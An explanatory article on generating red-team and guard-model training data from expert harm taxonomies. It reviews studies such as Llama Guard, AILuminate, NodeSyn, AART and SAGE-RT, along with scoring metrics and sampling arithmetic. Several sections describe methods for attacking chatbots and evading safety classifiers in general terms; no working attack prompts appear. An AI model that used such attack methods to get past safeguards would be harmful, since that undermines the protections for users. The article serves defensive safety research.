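# Expert risk taxonomies in the machine generation of red-team data

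## What is taxonomy-seeded red-team data, and what problem does it answer?

Taxonomy-seeded red-team data are example requests to an AI system, often paired with responses, that a language model writes to fit a list of harms that people have drawn up. Red-teaming means deliberately testing an AI system for harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour. The list is a risk taxonomy, a hierarchy that runs from broad categories such as fraud or weapons down to narrow subcategories. A person gives the model each subcategory as a seed, and the model generates many examples from it, some harmful and some harmless, each with a label. People then check at least some of the output. Developers use the results to test chatbots and, increasingly, to train the filters placed in front of them.

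### What a guard model needs

The filter is a guard model, a classifier that screens the requests going into an AI system, the responses coming out, or both. Because it is separate from the chatbot, a developer can change it without retraining the chatbot. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for openly released versions. The model, built at Meta, takes a conversation and a numbered list of forbidden categories as input. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories that the text violates. Besides the taxonomy, the researchers needed written guidelines on which text to allow and which to forbid in each category, because a category name alone does little to settle this.

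Malware interests both criminals and the people who defend networks against them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its own guard model, describes how a classifier that relies on keywords catches many harmful requests but also blocks the journalists, teachers and lawyers who use the same words. A guard model therefore has to learn from both harmful and harmless examples. The most useful harmless examples are hard negatives, which resemble harmful requests closely enough to mislead a classifier. Developers now use many examples of both kinds. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard models on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to the benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026), and the HaloGuard corpus has 1,259,451 records.

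Ordinary traffic contains too few harmful prompts to be a good source of them. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe building OpenAI's moderation classifier and report finding self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate, someone would have to read about 2.5 million random prompts to collect 1,000 examples. They improved the yield up to 22-fold by using an early version of the classifier to choose which prompts to label, but that version also needed training data.

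Red-teaming addresses the shortage by producing harmful requests on purpose. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice began in military war games, where a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, and later spread to cybersecurity. Red-teaming supplies a guard model with examples of what a determined user might type, including requests that do not yet appear in any log.

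### How developers score a guard model

A guard model makes a false positive when it flags a harmless example as harmful, and a false negative when it passes a harmful one. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. The table shows that guard's results on two invented test sets of 1,000 requests each.

| Measure | How to compute it | 50 harmful, 950 harmless | 500 harmful, 500 harmless |
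|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | harmful requests flagged ÷ all harmful requests | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | harmless requests flagged ÷ all harmless requests | 38 ÷ 950 = 4% | 20 ÷ 500 = 4% |
| Precision | harmful requests flagged ÷ all requests flagged | 40 ÷ 78 = 51% | 400 ÷ 420 = 95% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 62.5% | 87% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all requests | 95.2% | 88% |

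Accuracy is close to useless when harm is rare, because a guard that let everything through would score 95% on the first set. F1 combines precision and recall and falls sharply if either is low, so it is usually the main number reported. But it also depends on the balance of harmful and harmless examples in the test set (62.5% against 87% here, for identical behaviour), so F1 scores from different test sets can't be compared directly.

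A classifier's F1 score also depends on which classes it covers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tested a simple word-based classifier on Wikipedia comments, about a tenth of which were offensive. Its F1 was 94.8% when averaged across both classes, weighted by their frequency, and 71.4% on the offensive class alone.

### People as writers, models as writers

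Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier for offensive language, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. They retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the process for three rounds of 1,000 messages each.

In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which they used a language model to write test questions for a chatbot. They gave the model a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, put the questions to the chatbot, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies to half a million questions, a rate of 3.7%. They did this because handwritten tests are expensive, which limits their number and variety.

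Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the largest human effort of the period a few months later, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 American crowdworkers for Anthropic and collected 38,961 attacks on its chatbots. Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. At those rates, writing a corpus as large as HaloGuard's would cost roughly $2 million. The comparison is crude because a conversation takes more work than a single prompt, but model-written items cost far less. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, put their cost at about 50 cents per thousand.

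The dataset had limits besides its cost. About 50 of the workers wrote some 80% of the attacks, and a few padded their output with a fill-in-the-blank template. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic staff who probed the models informally found successful kinds of attack that the dataset lacked. Reviewers also had limited agreement when they re-rated a sample of attacks for success. Fleiss's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement) was 0.32 on a five-point scale and at most 0.55 on a yes-or-no version. These ratings measured whether an attack worked, not whether a request broke a written policy, but they are still a reason not to treat any single person's verdict as the truth.

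Models writing freely have a different weakness, which is that they produce many similar prompts. Perez and colleagues also trained their question-writer with rewards for provoking offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". *RedTopic* (2025) reports that, across existing attack methods, topic variety likewise falls as success rises.

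Clustering happens even without any such reward. Lingo and Chhajer asked a small OpenAI model for 200 batches of five exam questions, with no memory of earlier batches. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% nearly duplicated questions from the first 50 batches. The figure was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, and they tested no safety topics, so the rate for harmful requests is unknown. However, the cause they identify is general. Each call starts with no record of earlier ones, so the model returns to its most probable outputs. This repetition limits what a classifier can learn from the data, because 1,000 paraphrases of 50 ideas are in effect only 50 examples.

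Free generation also often leaves labels unchecked. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as their existing training set contained, and labeled each one as harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. A smaller set of 69,000 examples, which they curated around a known bias, did better. It raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, measured as precision averaged over all levels of recall, but lowered the score for extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. Synthetic data can help, but this was only one classifier, and the benefit depended on what the examples were for and who had reviewed them.

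Ganguli and colleagues proposed using a taxonomy to direct the search for attacks and free probing to find what the taxonomy lacks. Their reviewers had tagged attacks by topic and used "Other" so often that a fixed list looked incomplete, but open exploration had also left obvious gaps. Later projects used models to generate data within this approach. In *AART*, by Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), developers chose topics, regions and text formats, and a model turned them into test prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training data from written rules about forbidden and permitted content.

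### The loop in outline

The hybrid method is a cycle. Projects differ in how much of it they carry out, and people make a different decision at each step.

1. Experts write the categories and the rules for applying them. They decide what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, stress that nobody finds harm lying ready-made in the data: the choice of categories and prompts constructs it, and whatever the list omits gets neither examples nor tests.

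2. A model generates examples for each subcategory. People set the quotas: how many examples, in which languages and forms, with how many harmless counterparts. Without quotas the numbers follow the habits of whoever wrote the prompts. Inan and colleagues took theirs from Ganguli's crowdworkers and ended up with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm.

3. Judge models, people or both check the labels. A judge model is a language model that labels or filters examples against the written policy. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three commercial models labelled examples pooled from nine existing datasets, and human experts ruled on the 12,327 where the models disagreed. The experts' rulings are one human decision. Another, easier to overlook, is the choice to send people only the disputes, which leaves unexamined any error that all three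 models share.

4. The developer trains a classifier and sets its threshold, the score above which it blocks. A lower threshold misses less harm and blocks more innocent requests. How many of one to accept for the other is a judgement about users and risks that the data cannot make.

5. People probe the trained classifier. Markov and colleagues discovered in this way that the "#" symbol pushed up hate scores, probably because so many of their hateful training examples were short tweets, and that the word "black" did the same even in a sentence about cats. A person has to think of trying the odd case and then recognise the verdict as wrong.

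6. The developers revise the categories, the labels or the data, and the cycle starts again. Here they have to work out where the fault lies. Markov and colleagues patched the "#" and "black" errors with new synthetic examples and a different mix of sources. When annotators and auditors disagreed about a label, they rewrote the instructions instead.

People may not be needed at every one of these points. *BARRED* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a task description and a few unlabelled examples and has models debate each label, with no human check. Small classifiers trained on its output matched or beat much larger models on four tasks. This result suggests that human checking may not always be worth the effort, although someone still had to write the task description, and the paper lists human feedback as a future improvement.

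### Data for testing and data for training

The same prompt can be used to test a model or to train a classifier, but testing and training have different data requirements. Perez and colleagues point out that test cases don't need to be perfect, as long as a few among thousands or millions provoke a failure. A dull or mislabelled test wastes a little computing time, and a person can recheck anything flagged as a failure. In training, however, every example affects the classifier. Wrong labels teach it to misclassify requests, duplicates give one kind of request too much weight, and too few harmless examples teach it to block too much.

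Moving data from one use to the other therefore takes work. Ganguli's attacks came from people trying to make a chatbot misbehave. To train Llama Guard on them, Inan and colleagues kept only the opening prompt of each conversation, generated new responses with their own model, and had an in-house red team give the prompts and responses new labels. This produced 13,997 examples.

The experiment by Dinan and colleagues shows that successful attacks are not always good training data. Three rounds of training on attacks raised their classifier's F1 on the attack messages from 0 to 67.6 but lowered its F1 on ordinary Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0. A comparison classifier, trained on the same number of offensive messages written without trying to fool a model, reached only 41.8 on the attacks but still scored 82.1 on Wikipedia. Which classifier is the better filter depends on whether its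 users are likely to try to evade it.

The original classifier's starting score was 0 because workers could submit only messages that it had passed. In the third round, workers had to get messages past both the original and the second-round classifier, so the second-round classifier also scored 0 on those messages, while the first-round classifier scored 32.1. A test set built against one model reflects what it took to beat that model. It cannot rank that model fairly against others, so these scores are not evidence that retraining made the classifier worse.

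A related difficulty is that testing a classifier on a held-out part of a synthetic corpus shows only whether it has learned the generator's idea of the policy, including any blind spots. Real users may phrase things differently or want things missing from the taxonomy. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets aside part of its own corpus for testing but bases its main claims on seven benchmarks built by other groups. On these, by the developer's own measurements, the smaller of its two models averages an F1 of 90.9 with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Such benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful requests than Markov and colleagues found in live traffic, so the precision behind that F1 would not carry over to a working service.

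## How do experts build the taxonomy, and how detailed should it be?

People who write risk taxonomies draw on the law, company policies, records of past harm and their own judgement. Most taxonomies combine several of these sources, each of which has gaps.

### Where the categories come from

The law is the easiest source of categories to defend. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, relied on it for the taxonomy behind AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts. The trial version, v0.5, listed 13 hazards and tested seven of them. According to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, the list concentrated on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions.

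Legal categories tend to be broad. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares rules from the EU, the US and China with AI companies' policies. It concludes that governments concentrate on risks to society and often leave out narrower risks that company policies mention, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

AIR 2024 builds its taxonomy from the bottom up. It takes risks directly from regulations and company policies and sorts them into four levels, with four broad categories at the top and 314 specific ones at the bottom. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark built on this taxonomy, lists nine companies whose policies AIR 2024 draws on, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu. This method cannot find a risk that no regulator or company has written down.

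Experience with real systems can supply some of what is missing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents the threat classification that Microsoft's testers use and recommends concentrating on harms likely to occur in practice. Published research on past harms is another source, and the Google project NodeSyn, described below, searches it automatically.

Someone still has to decide what goes on the list. At MLCommons this was a working group with eight volunteer-led workstreams, which chose the hazards by consensus. The group was open to anyone, but Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, acknowledge that most members were researchers and engineers. Version 1.0 has 12 hazards in three groups:

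- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which are harmful only in some settings: sexual content and specialized advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral).

Several of the listed hazards, such as medical advice without a disclaimer, are not crimes in most places, so the list now extends beyond its legal starting point. *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that AILuminate version 1.1, released in February 2025, added French.

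### Naming a harm and stating what is permitted

As with Llama Guard, each category name needs to come with a specification of what is permitted and what is forbidden.

AILuminate's standard defines acceptable and unacceptable responses for every hazard. For instance, a chatbot may describe violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. For child sexual exploitation, even describing the abuse is unacceptable, a difference that readers could not infer from the category names.

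Other rules settle points on which reasonable people would differ. Smoking and extreme sports do not count as self-harm, so a chatbot may encourage them. Medical advice is acceptable as long as it includes a disclaimer, and annotators ignore whether the advice is correct. A false and damaging claim is defamation if it concerns a living person, but acceptable if the person died at least 25 years ago. The definitions do not cover people who died more recently. A model generating hundreds of defamation examples would probably soon produce one about such a person, and somebody would have to decide which rule applies.

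The standard also covers unclear cases. Annotators should treat truly ambiguous text as benign and send borderline cases for review. They should allow common knowledge that is too general to act on, and let characters in a story say things the chatbot may not say in its own voice.

These rules apply to responses, and annotators consult the prompt only for context and signs of intent. A developer who wants a guard model to screen requests therefore needs a further rule about when a request is harmful by itself. Sharma and colleagues generated training data from written rules they call a constitution, which is also a specification in this sense.

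### Product rules or a general list?

Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that testing should start from the safety specification of a particular product and treat abstract ethical principles or social biases as a lower priority. They give three main reasons.

First, the same text can be harmful in one product and useful in another. A tool that helps novelists brainstorm might need to discuss crime or write erotica, while a maths tutor for children should do neither. Second, a product can be dangerous even if the model inside it is safe. An AI agent may safely create and save a sensitive image or send an email, but emailing that image to the wrong person does harm. A taxonomy of harmful text would miss this. Third, a product gives the tester something definite to test. "Financial misuse" is too vague to test until someone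 specifies the product, what the attacker wants it to do and what would count as success.

This is a position paper, so its case rests on reasoning and not on a trial in which product-specific testing found more failures.

The product-first approach also gives little guidance to a company that sells one guard model to many customers and cannot know which products the model will protect. A general taxonomy suits that company better. It also lets people compare systems, and Ghosh and colleagues list a common language for minimum safety requirements first among AILuminate's aims. A general taxonomy can also cover situations that a product team never considered, such as someone mentioning suicide to a shopping assistant.

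In practice the two positions are fairly close. Wang and colleagues accept that a general-purpose model offered directly to customers needs much the same rules as the product. They also accept that researchers without a specification should infer a plausible one from industry practice or the developer's stated goals. AILuminate lets users switch off the contextual hazards, and Peter Mattson of MLCommons describes AILuminate's subject as "AI product safety" in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). A sensible procedure is to start from a general list, remove the risks that describe what the product is meant to do, add those that its tools and users create, and then write the rules for each category.

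### NodeSyn: experts above, a trained generator below

The lowest level of a taxonomy can have hundreds or thousands of entries, which are slow to write by hand. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google divided the work between people and models.

NodeSyn's taxonomies have three levels. For the concept "cultural representation", one branch runs from heritage to culinary to recipes. A language model drafted levels 1 and 2 from a definition of the concept, and eleven researchers with sociotechnical and linguistic expertise reviewed the drafts. Three of them checked each item for accuracy, completeness, specificity and relevance, and the majority decided. Agreement was consistently 90% or higher. But the researchers were judging a finished draft, and people can easily agree when most items look acceptable, so the high agreement doesn't show that they would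 have written the same categories themselves.

The experts disagreed significantly at level 3 (the paper gives no figure), and the team decided that annotating by hand for every new evaluation was impractical. They instead built a taxonomy generator, TaG, by fine-tuning a model on 2,576 expert-made instances. Each instance contained a concept, a description, entries for all three levels, a country and a language. Only about a quarter of the instances concerned AI safety policies, including 127 on self-harm or suicide and 19 on harassment. The rest covered sensitive subjects such as politics, education and employment.

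The team first compared TaG's level 3 terms with the experts' terms using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of terms that two lists share by the number of distinct terms in the two lists combined. The average was 0.70 for TaG and 0.54 for the base model. Four reviewers then rated the output on 531 topics without knowing which model had produced which taxonomy. TaG's accuracy was 88%, against 60% for the base model. All of these topics came from education and culture, so the 88% may not hold for self-harm or weapons.

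Fine-tuning also doesn't resolve the experts' disagreement. TaG will consistently reproduce the choices in its training data, whether or not other experts would accept them. Rashid and colleagues say future versions should ideally have several data creators for each country or language.

To turn the taxonomy into test queries, a model with access to Google Search looks for published work on each topic and extracts the occupations, demographic groups and countries involved. Another prompt combines these details with the taxonomy entries. The team put the queries to four chatbots, called Models A to D, and compared these queries with human-written and generic synthetic ones. A single language model rated the answers. Medical advice answers failed if they had no disclaimer, and self-harm answers failed if the model rated them harmful or risky.

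| Failure rate (%) | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn, levels 1–2 | NodeSyn, levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, Model A | 20.28 | 9.00 | 23.56 | 26.74 |
| Medical advice, Model B | 31.80 | 5.10 | 26.15 | 32.29 |
| Medical advice, Model C | 17.51 | 6.90 | 26.72 | 31.25 |
| Medical advice, Model D | 24.88 | 5.10 | 22.99 | 28.82 |
| **Medical advice, average** | 23.62 | 6.53 | 24.86 | 29.78 |
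| Self-harm, Model A | 15.92 | 14.00 | 22.60 | 25.49 |
| Self-harm, Model B | 8.93 | 2.00 | 15.38 | 15.88 |
| Self-harm, Model C | 1.93 | 2.25 | 7.45 | 9.89 |
| Self-harm, Model D | 4.76 | 2.00 | 9.62 | 14.62 |
| **Self-harm, average** | 7.89 | 5.06 | 13.76 | 16.47 |

The paper's headline claim of a failure rate up to five times that of human-written queries comes from one comparison, self-harm on Model C. On average, the full NodeSyn queries produced about twice as many failures as the human-written ones for self-harm and 1.3 times as many for medical advice. On Model B, the two sets of medical advice queries produced almost the same number of failures.

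The baselines also complicate the comparison. For the human-written self-harm queries, the paper cites a study on detecting suicidal ideation in social media forums, where people were not trying to test a chatbot. The instructions for the generic medical queries called for explicit requests that try to get around the safeguards. Because these requests were more obvious than the NodeSyn queries, they may have triggered more disclaimers.

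### Did the third level help?

The comparison between the last two columns is fairer because the same pipeline produced both sets. Adding level 3 raised the failure rate in all eight cases, by 0.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But about three-quarters of NodeSyn's advantage over the generic queries already appeared at level 2.

Rashid and colleagues report that both average increases are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0027 for medical advice and 0.0076 for self-harm. These p-values are probably too low. The published medical percentages are consistent with 348 queries at level 2 and 288 at level 3, and the reported p-value follows if each of the four models' answers counts as an independent observation. But the models answered the same queries, and a query that one model fails on may well make another fail too. In the extreme case where all four always failed together, the medical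 p-value would be about 0.08, so a p-value that accounted for the actual overlap would fall between 0.0027 and 0.08.

It is also unclear how harmful the extra failures are. Questions about malpractice liability and emergency protocols were among the main sources of the medical failures. A chatbot that explains malpractice liability without saying that it isn't a doctor breaks the rule, but this is much less serious than recommending a dangerous dose.

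Reviewers checked 700 of the automated results and found 60 errors, or 8.57%. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between levels 2 and 3, but a rater that was systematically harsher on answers to specific questions could create a false one. The paper recommends that future work add a second rater from another model family, which would help to rule this out. Because the chatbots are anonymous, outsiders can't repeat the test on the same models or judge how current they were.

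The team also ran the self-harm data through three guard models, which were also anonymous. Guard Model B passed 56.35% of the full NodeSyn queries as safe, compared with 13.69% of the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues see this as a deficiency in the guard, but some of those verdicts may be correct. The human review checked whether queries were relevant to self-harm, not whether they were harmful, and many were written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals. NodeSyn's queries would therefore need labels before anyone could train a guard model on them.

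### Could a model write the taxonomy alone?

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) presents Simula, a system that can build taxonomies without expert input. Given a description of the desired dataset, a model proposes ways the examples should vary, and a person or a model can accept or reject each proposal. The model then expands each accepted proposal into a tree. At every node, it generates several sets of possible subcategories, and a second model call reviews them and adds, removes, merges or edits entries. Before moving down a level, the model can write a plan to keep the branches equally detailed.

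The researchers compared Simula's output with six published expert taxonomies, two of which concern harm. One covers harmful content online and the other covers the risks of language models.

| Measure | What it means | Online harmful content | Risks of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | share of valid expert entries that the model also produced | 0.749 | 0.867 |
| Soundness | share of the model's entries that were relevant and not duplicates | 0.980 | 1.000 |
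| Novelty | valid entries found only in the model's version ÷ valid expert entries | 0.865 | 0.267 |
| Coverage | completeness + novelty | 1.614 | 1.134 |

Simula did much better than a single prompt, which reached a completeness of only 0.588 and 0.467 on the two taxonomies, and it added many plausible entries. But it missed a quarter of the experts' entries in one taxonomy and 13% in the other. The coverage score doesn't show these gaps, because each new entry makes up for a missing one. A taxonomy could score well above 1 and still lack the category that matters most to a particular product.

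The scores may also overstate how well the model did. The judge came from the same model family as the generator, a limitation that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The two expert taxonomies date from 2020 and 2022, so the generator may have seen them in training. The judge may also have been lenient where there was no accepted answer to check against. It rated only 34% of Simula's entries as sound for the classification of minerals, which has an accepted answer, but it accepted nearly every entry about harm.

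A model can evidently produce a useful first draft of a taxonomy and suggest categories that experts overlooked. Comparing lists of category names does not test whether a model can write acceptable rules about what is permitted. For example, whether a chatbot may give medical advice with a disclaimer depends on who the users are and how much risk the developer will accept. Someone responsible for the product has to decide that, even if a model drafts the wording.

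### The costs of finer detail

More subcategories lead a generator to produce less obvious examples, but they do not guarantee better training data. Davidson and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic data for tasks in cybersecurity, law, mathematics and other academic subjects. When they used the full depth of the taxonomy without extra variation inside each subcategory, the model did no better than the shallow baseline on legal questions, and its school maths results improved slightly more slowly as the dataset grew. Combining depth with variation inside subcategories worked better on every dataset. None of these tasks was safety classification, so the results may not apply to it.

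A more detailed taxonomy also leaves fewer prompts for each category. AILuminate's official test set has 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 for each of its 12 hazards. The same prompts divided equally among AIR 2024's 314 categories would provide about 38 each. If a chatbot's true failure rate were 20%, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 13 points with 38. Scores for individual AIR 2024 categories would then be too noisy to rank.

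A developer can generate more training examples, but human checking is harder to expand. Checking just 20 examples from each category would mean reading 240 for AILuminate's hazards, 6,280 for AIR 2024 and 58,800 for HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories.

How a taxonomy divides its subject also affects the balance of the data. In AIR 2024, 145 of the 314 narrowest categories belong to the branch that covers fundamental rights, discrimination, privacy and criminal activity. Equal quotas for every category would give that branch 46% of the examples, regardless of its share of the risk.

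Finer categories are also more likely to overlap. Even AILuminate's 12 categories overlap, since a threat motivated by hatred could come under nonviolent crimes or hate. Ghosh and colleagues avoid many disputes by asking annotators only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, not which one. This works for a safe-or-unsafe label, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to count examples by subcategory or find out where a guard model is weak.

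Omissions can also accumulate. Davidson and colleagues warn that each expansion risks missing a branch and everything beneath it. If a generator found 90% of the relevant entries at each step, only 73% of the narrowest entries would remain after three steps. Expert review is especially valuable at the upper levels, where a mistake removes the most material.

The narrowest categories don't all need their own rules and scores. NodeSyn's level 3 entries are essentially keywords that make the generated queries more specific. A developer can use these narrow categories to vary the examples, but label and score them at a broader level, where experts agree more and there is enough data to measure. A subcategory needs a separate rule only when the policy treats it differently, as AILuminate does with smoking and self-injury.

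## How does a model turn categories into training examples?

If a developer gives a model only a subcategory, such as tax fraud, and asks for 500 requests, many of them will probably describe the same few schemes. Developers therefore combine the subcategory with other facts about the request, such as who is asking, why, in which language and in what form. Each combination is called a cell, and the model writes requests for one cell at a time.

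### From a category to a labelled record

The developer first decides which factors matter for the product. A guard model for a tax adviser's chatbot might need examples from employees, shop owners and accountants, in two languages, as short questions and as long emails. A program then picks one combination of these factors and fills in a template: "Write a short email in Spanish in which a shop owner asks what happens if she files her tax return late." The instruction should also contain the rule for the subcategory and specify whether the example should break it, so that each example has an intended label before the model writes it.

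Generators sometimes refuse, because most chatbots have learned to decline harmful requests and many also decline to write examples of them. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, found that two supposedly uncensored public models still refused many of the tasks. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trains to be useful but not to avoid harm. Even this model refused occasionally, so they had another model find and remove the refusals, and they recommend removing off-topic replies as well. Refusals left in the data are mislabeled, and one labeled "harmful response" teaches a classifier that refusing is harmful.

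The program also has to filter out duplicates. It can measure how much wording a new example shares with earlier ones, or compare numerical representations of their meaning, and drop anything too similar. The limit has to be strict enough to catch paraphrases but loose enough to keep useful variations. Refusals and duplicates are unlikely to be spread evenly across the cells, so the program has to refill the cells after either kind of filtering. Otherwise the cells that are hardest for the model to write for end up with the fewest examples.

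The last step is to store the subcategory and the other factors with each example. A developer can then count the examples for each combination, trace a batch of bad ones to a faulty template, and regenerate a single category when its rule changes. These labels record only what was requested, so a person or a judge model still has to check that each example matches them.

### A worked example

Suppose a parcel company wants a classifier that recognises complaints. The complaints fall into four subcategories (late, lost, damaged and misdelivered parcels) and come from three user groups (private senders, online shops and recipients). They come in three forms (one-line messages, emails and phone transcripts) and two languages (English and Spanish). That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, or cells. The company has a budget of 720 examples, or ten per cell.

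A model that generates freely will fill some cells much faster than others. In a hypothetical case, 80% of the examples might land in ten cells, while the rest scatter evenly at random over the other 62.

| | Free generation | Quota of ten per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the ten favoured cells | 0.8 × 720 = 576, or 57.6 each | 100, or 10 each |
| Examples in the other 62 cells | 0.2 × 720 = 144, or 2.3 each | 620, or 10 each |
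| Cells expected to be empty | about 6 | 0 |

The figure of 6 is the expected number of cells with no examples. Each of the 144 scattered examples misses a particular cell with probability 61/62, so all of them miss it with probability (61/62)^144, or about 0.096. Multiplying by 62 cells gives 5.96. By the same method, about 20 of the 62 cells would have at most one example.

The company could generate more, but it would need 620 ÷ 0.2 = 3,100 examples to bring the average in the neglected cells up to ten, and some of those cells would still fall short.

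A quota sets the number of examples in each cell but doesn't make them varied or realistic. Ten Spanish phone transcripts about lost parcels may all open with the same sentence, or sound unlike real callers. Equal quotas also hide how common each complaint is. The 720 examples would not show it if the company received a hundred complaints about late parcels for every one about a misdelivered parcel. The number of cells also grows quickly. One more factor with five values would turn 72 cells into 360, which would need 3,600 examples at ten each.

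### AART: crossing topics, formats and regions

AART, an early version of this method, starts without a ready-made taxonomy. To demonstrate it, Radharapu and colleagues imagined an English-language writing tool with users worldwide, whose developers wanted to stop it from giving out information about dangerous or illegal activities. A model listed activities, text formats and regions. Developers are then supposed to delete unsuitable entries and decide how many examples to generate for each of the rest. The team skipped this step in the demonstration to show the range of the raw output, but they call it critical for real products.

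The program ran several times for each activity, drawing a format and a region at random each time, and produced 3,269 prompts. According to the stored format labels, the prompts were spread unevenly across formats. How-to guides made up 5% of the prompts, and 13 formats appeared only once each. Radharapu and colleagues, who had done neither, suggest revising the lists or rebalancing the mix.

They also read 120 of the prompts. The requested activity appeared in 99.2% and the region in 96.7%, but only 85.0% used one of the formats sensibly. The sample was partly selected by keyword, so these percentages may not hold for the whole dataset. Still, the model does not always follow the format it is given. At 85% compliance, a cell with a quota of ten would contain eight or nine examples that used a format sensibly.

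To see whether crossing factors made a difference, the researchers counted keywords for the three factors in several datasets. Activities from the list appeared in 38.4% of AART's prompts and 3.2% of Ganguli's crowdworker attacks. That comparison is unfair to the crowdworkers, who were not writing for this imaginary product. A more useful one is with an automated method that the team adapted from Perez and colleagues for the same scenario:

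| Share of prompts with a matching keyword (%) | Adapted from Perez and colleagues | AART |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 21.0 | 38.4 |
| Text format | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| Region | 0.0 | 41.0 |

The largest gains were in format and region, which were almost absent from free generation. Keyword counts miss indirect references, so the true shares are probably higher.

### SAGE-RT: more categories and longer source texts

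Kumar and colleagues, at the security company Enkrypt AI, thought AART's prompts were too repetitive and too blunt. They started from an existing taxonomy, ALERT, which has six broad categories and 32 subcategories. Some of the subcategories are catch-alls labelled "other", which give a generator little guidance, so they had a model divide the 32 subcategories into 320 narrower "leaf" categories.

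For each leaf category, one model writes instructions for longer texts, such as blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts, and another model writes the texts. A model then extracts requests from each text in nine styles, including direct questions, stories and coding tasks. Later rounds rewrite the requests to make them more varied. Writing the texts first, instead of asking for test prompts directly, is useful because an article on a subject includes details and stages that are not in the taxonomy.

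The dataset has 51,000 prompts. Each record includes the prompt's three levels of category, its source text and its style of request, along with two responses, one from an uncensored model and one from a safety-trained model. Developers can use the two responses to train a chatbot to prefer the safe response.

The number of leaf categories is uncertain because the abstract gives 279 and the body of the paper gives 320. The sizes multiply as in the parcel example, so with four text formats, five texts for each and nine styles, 279 categories would produce 50,220 prompts in one round, and 320 would produce 57,600. The count of 279 fits the published total better, though extra rounds or filtering could also explain the difference.

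Kumar and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate against GPT-4o across the subcategories. They make clear that this means at least one prompt in each subcategory worked. The rate rises with the number of prompts tried, so it is a poor measure of how often GPT-4o failed.

The paper presents the pipeline as completely synthetic. Humans mainly contributed the top of the taxonomy, the definitions of the nine styles and a few sample prompts. The success rate does not show whether an expert would have accepted the 320 categories, or whether each prompt belongs in the category stored with it.

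### From single requests to an agent's actions

An AI agent acts through tools, for instance by reading files or sending payments. It can do harm halfway through a task and still finish with a harmless message. A guard model for agents therefore needs whole trajectories, which are records of the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs.

*Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, extends factor-crossing to trajectories. Its taxonomy has three independent dimensions: the source of the risk (8 categories), the way the agent fails (14) and the resulting harm (10). The program samples one category from each, which gives 1,120 possible combinations. A trajectory might combine unreliable information, a failure to check it and a financial loss.

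The program also decides in advance whether the trajectory will be safe or unsafe, and selects tools from a library of about 10,000. A planning model then writes a task and a sequence of steps, and decides when the risk appears. Other models play the user, the agent and the tools. In a safe trajectory, the threat still appears, but the agent notices it and responds properly. This prevents a classifier from learning that any sign of a threat means the agent is unsafe. The paired counterfactuals that people write for chatbots have a similar purpose.

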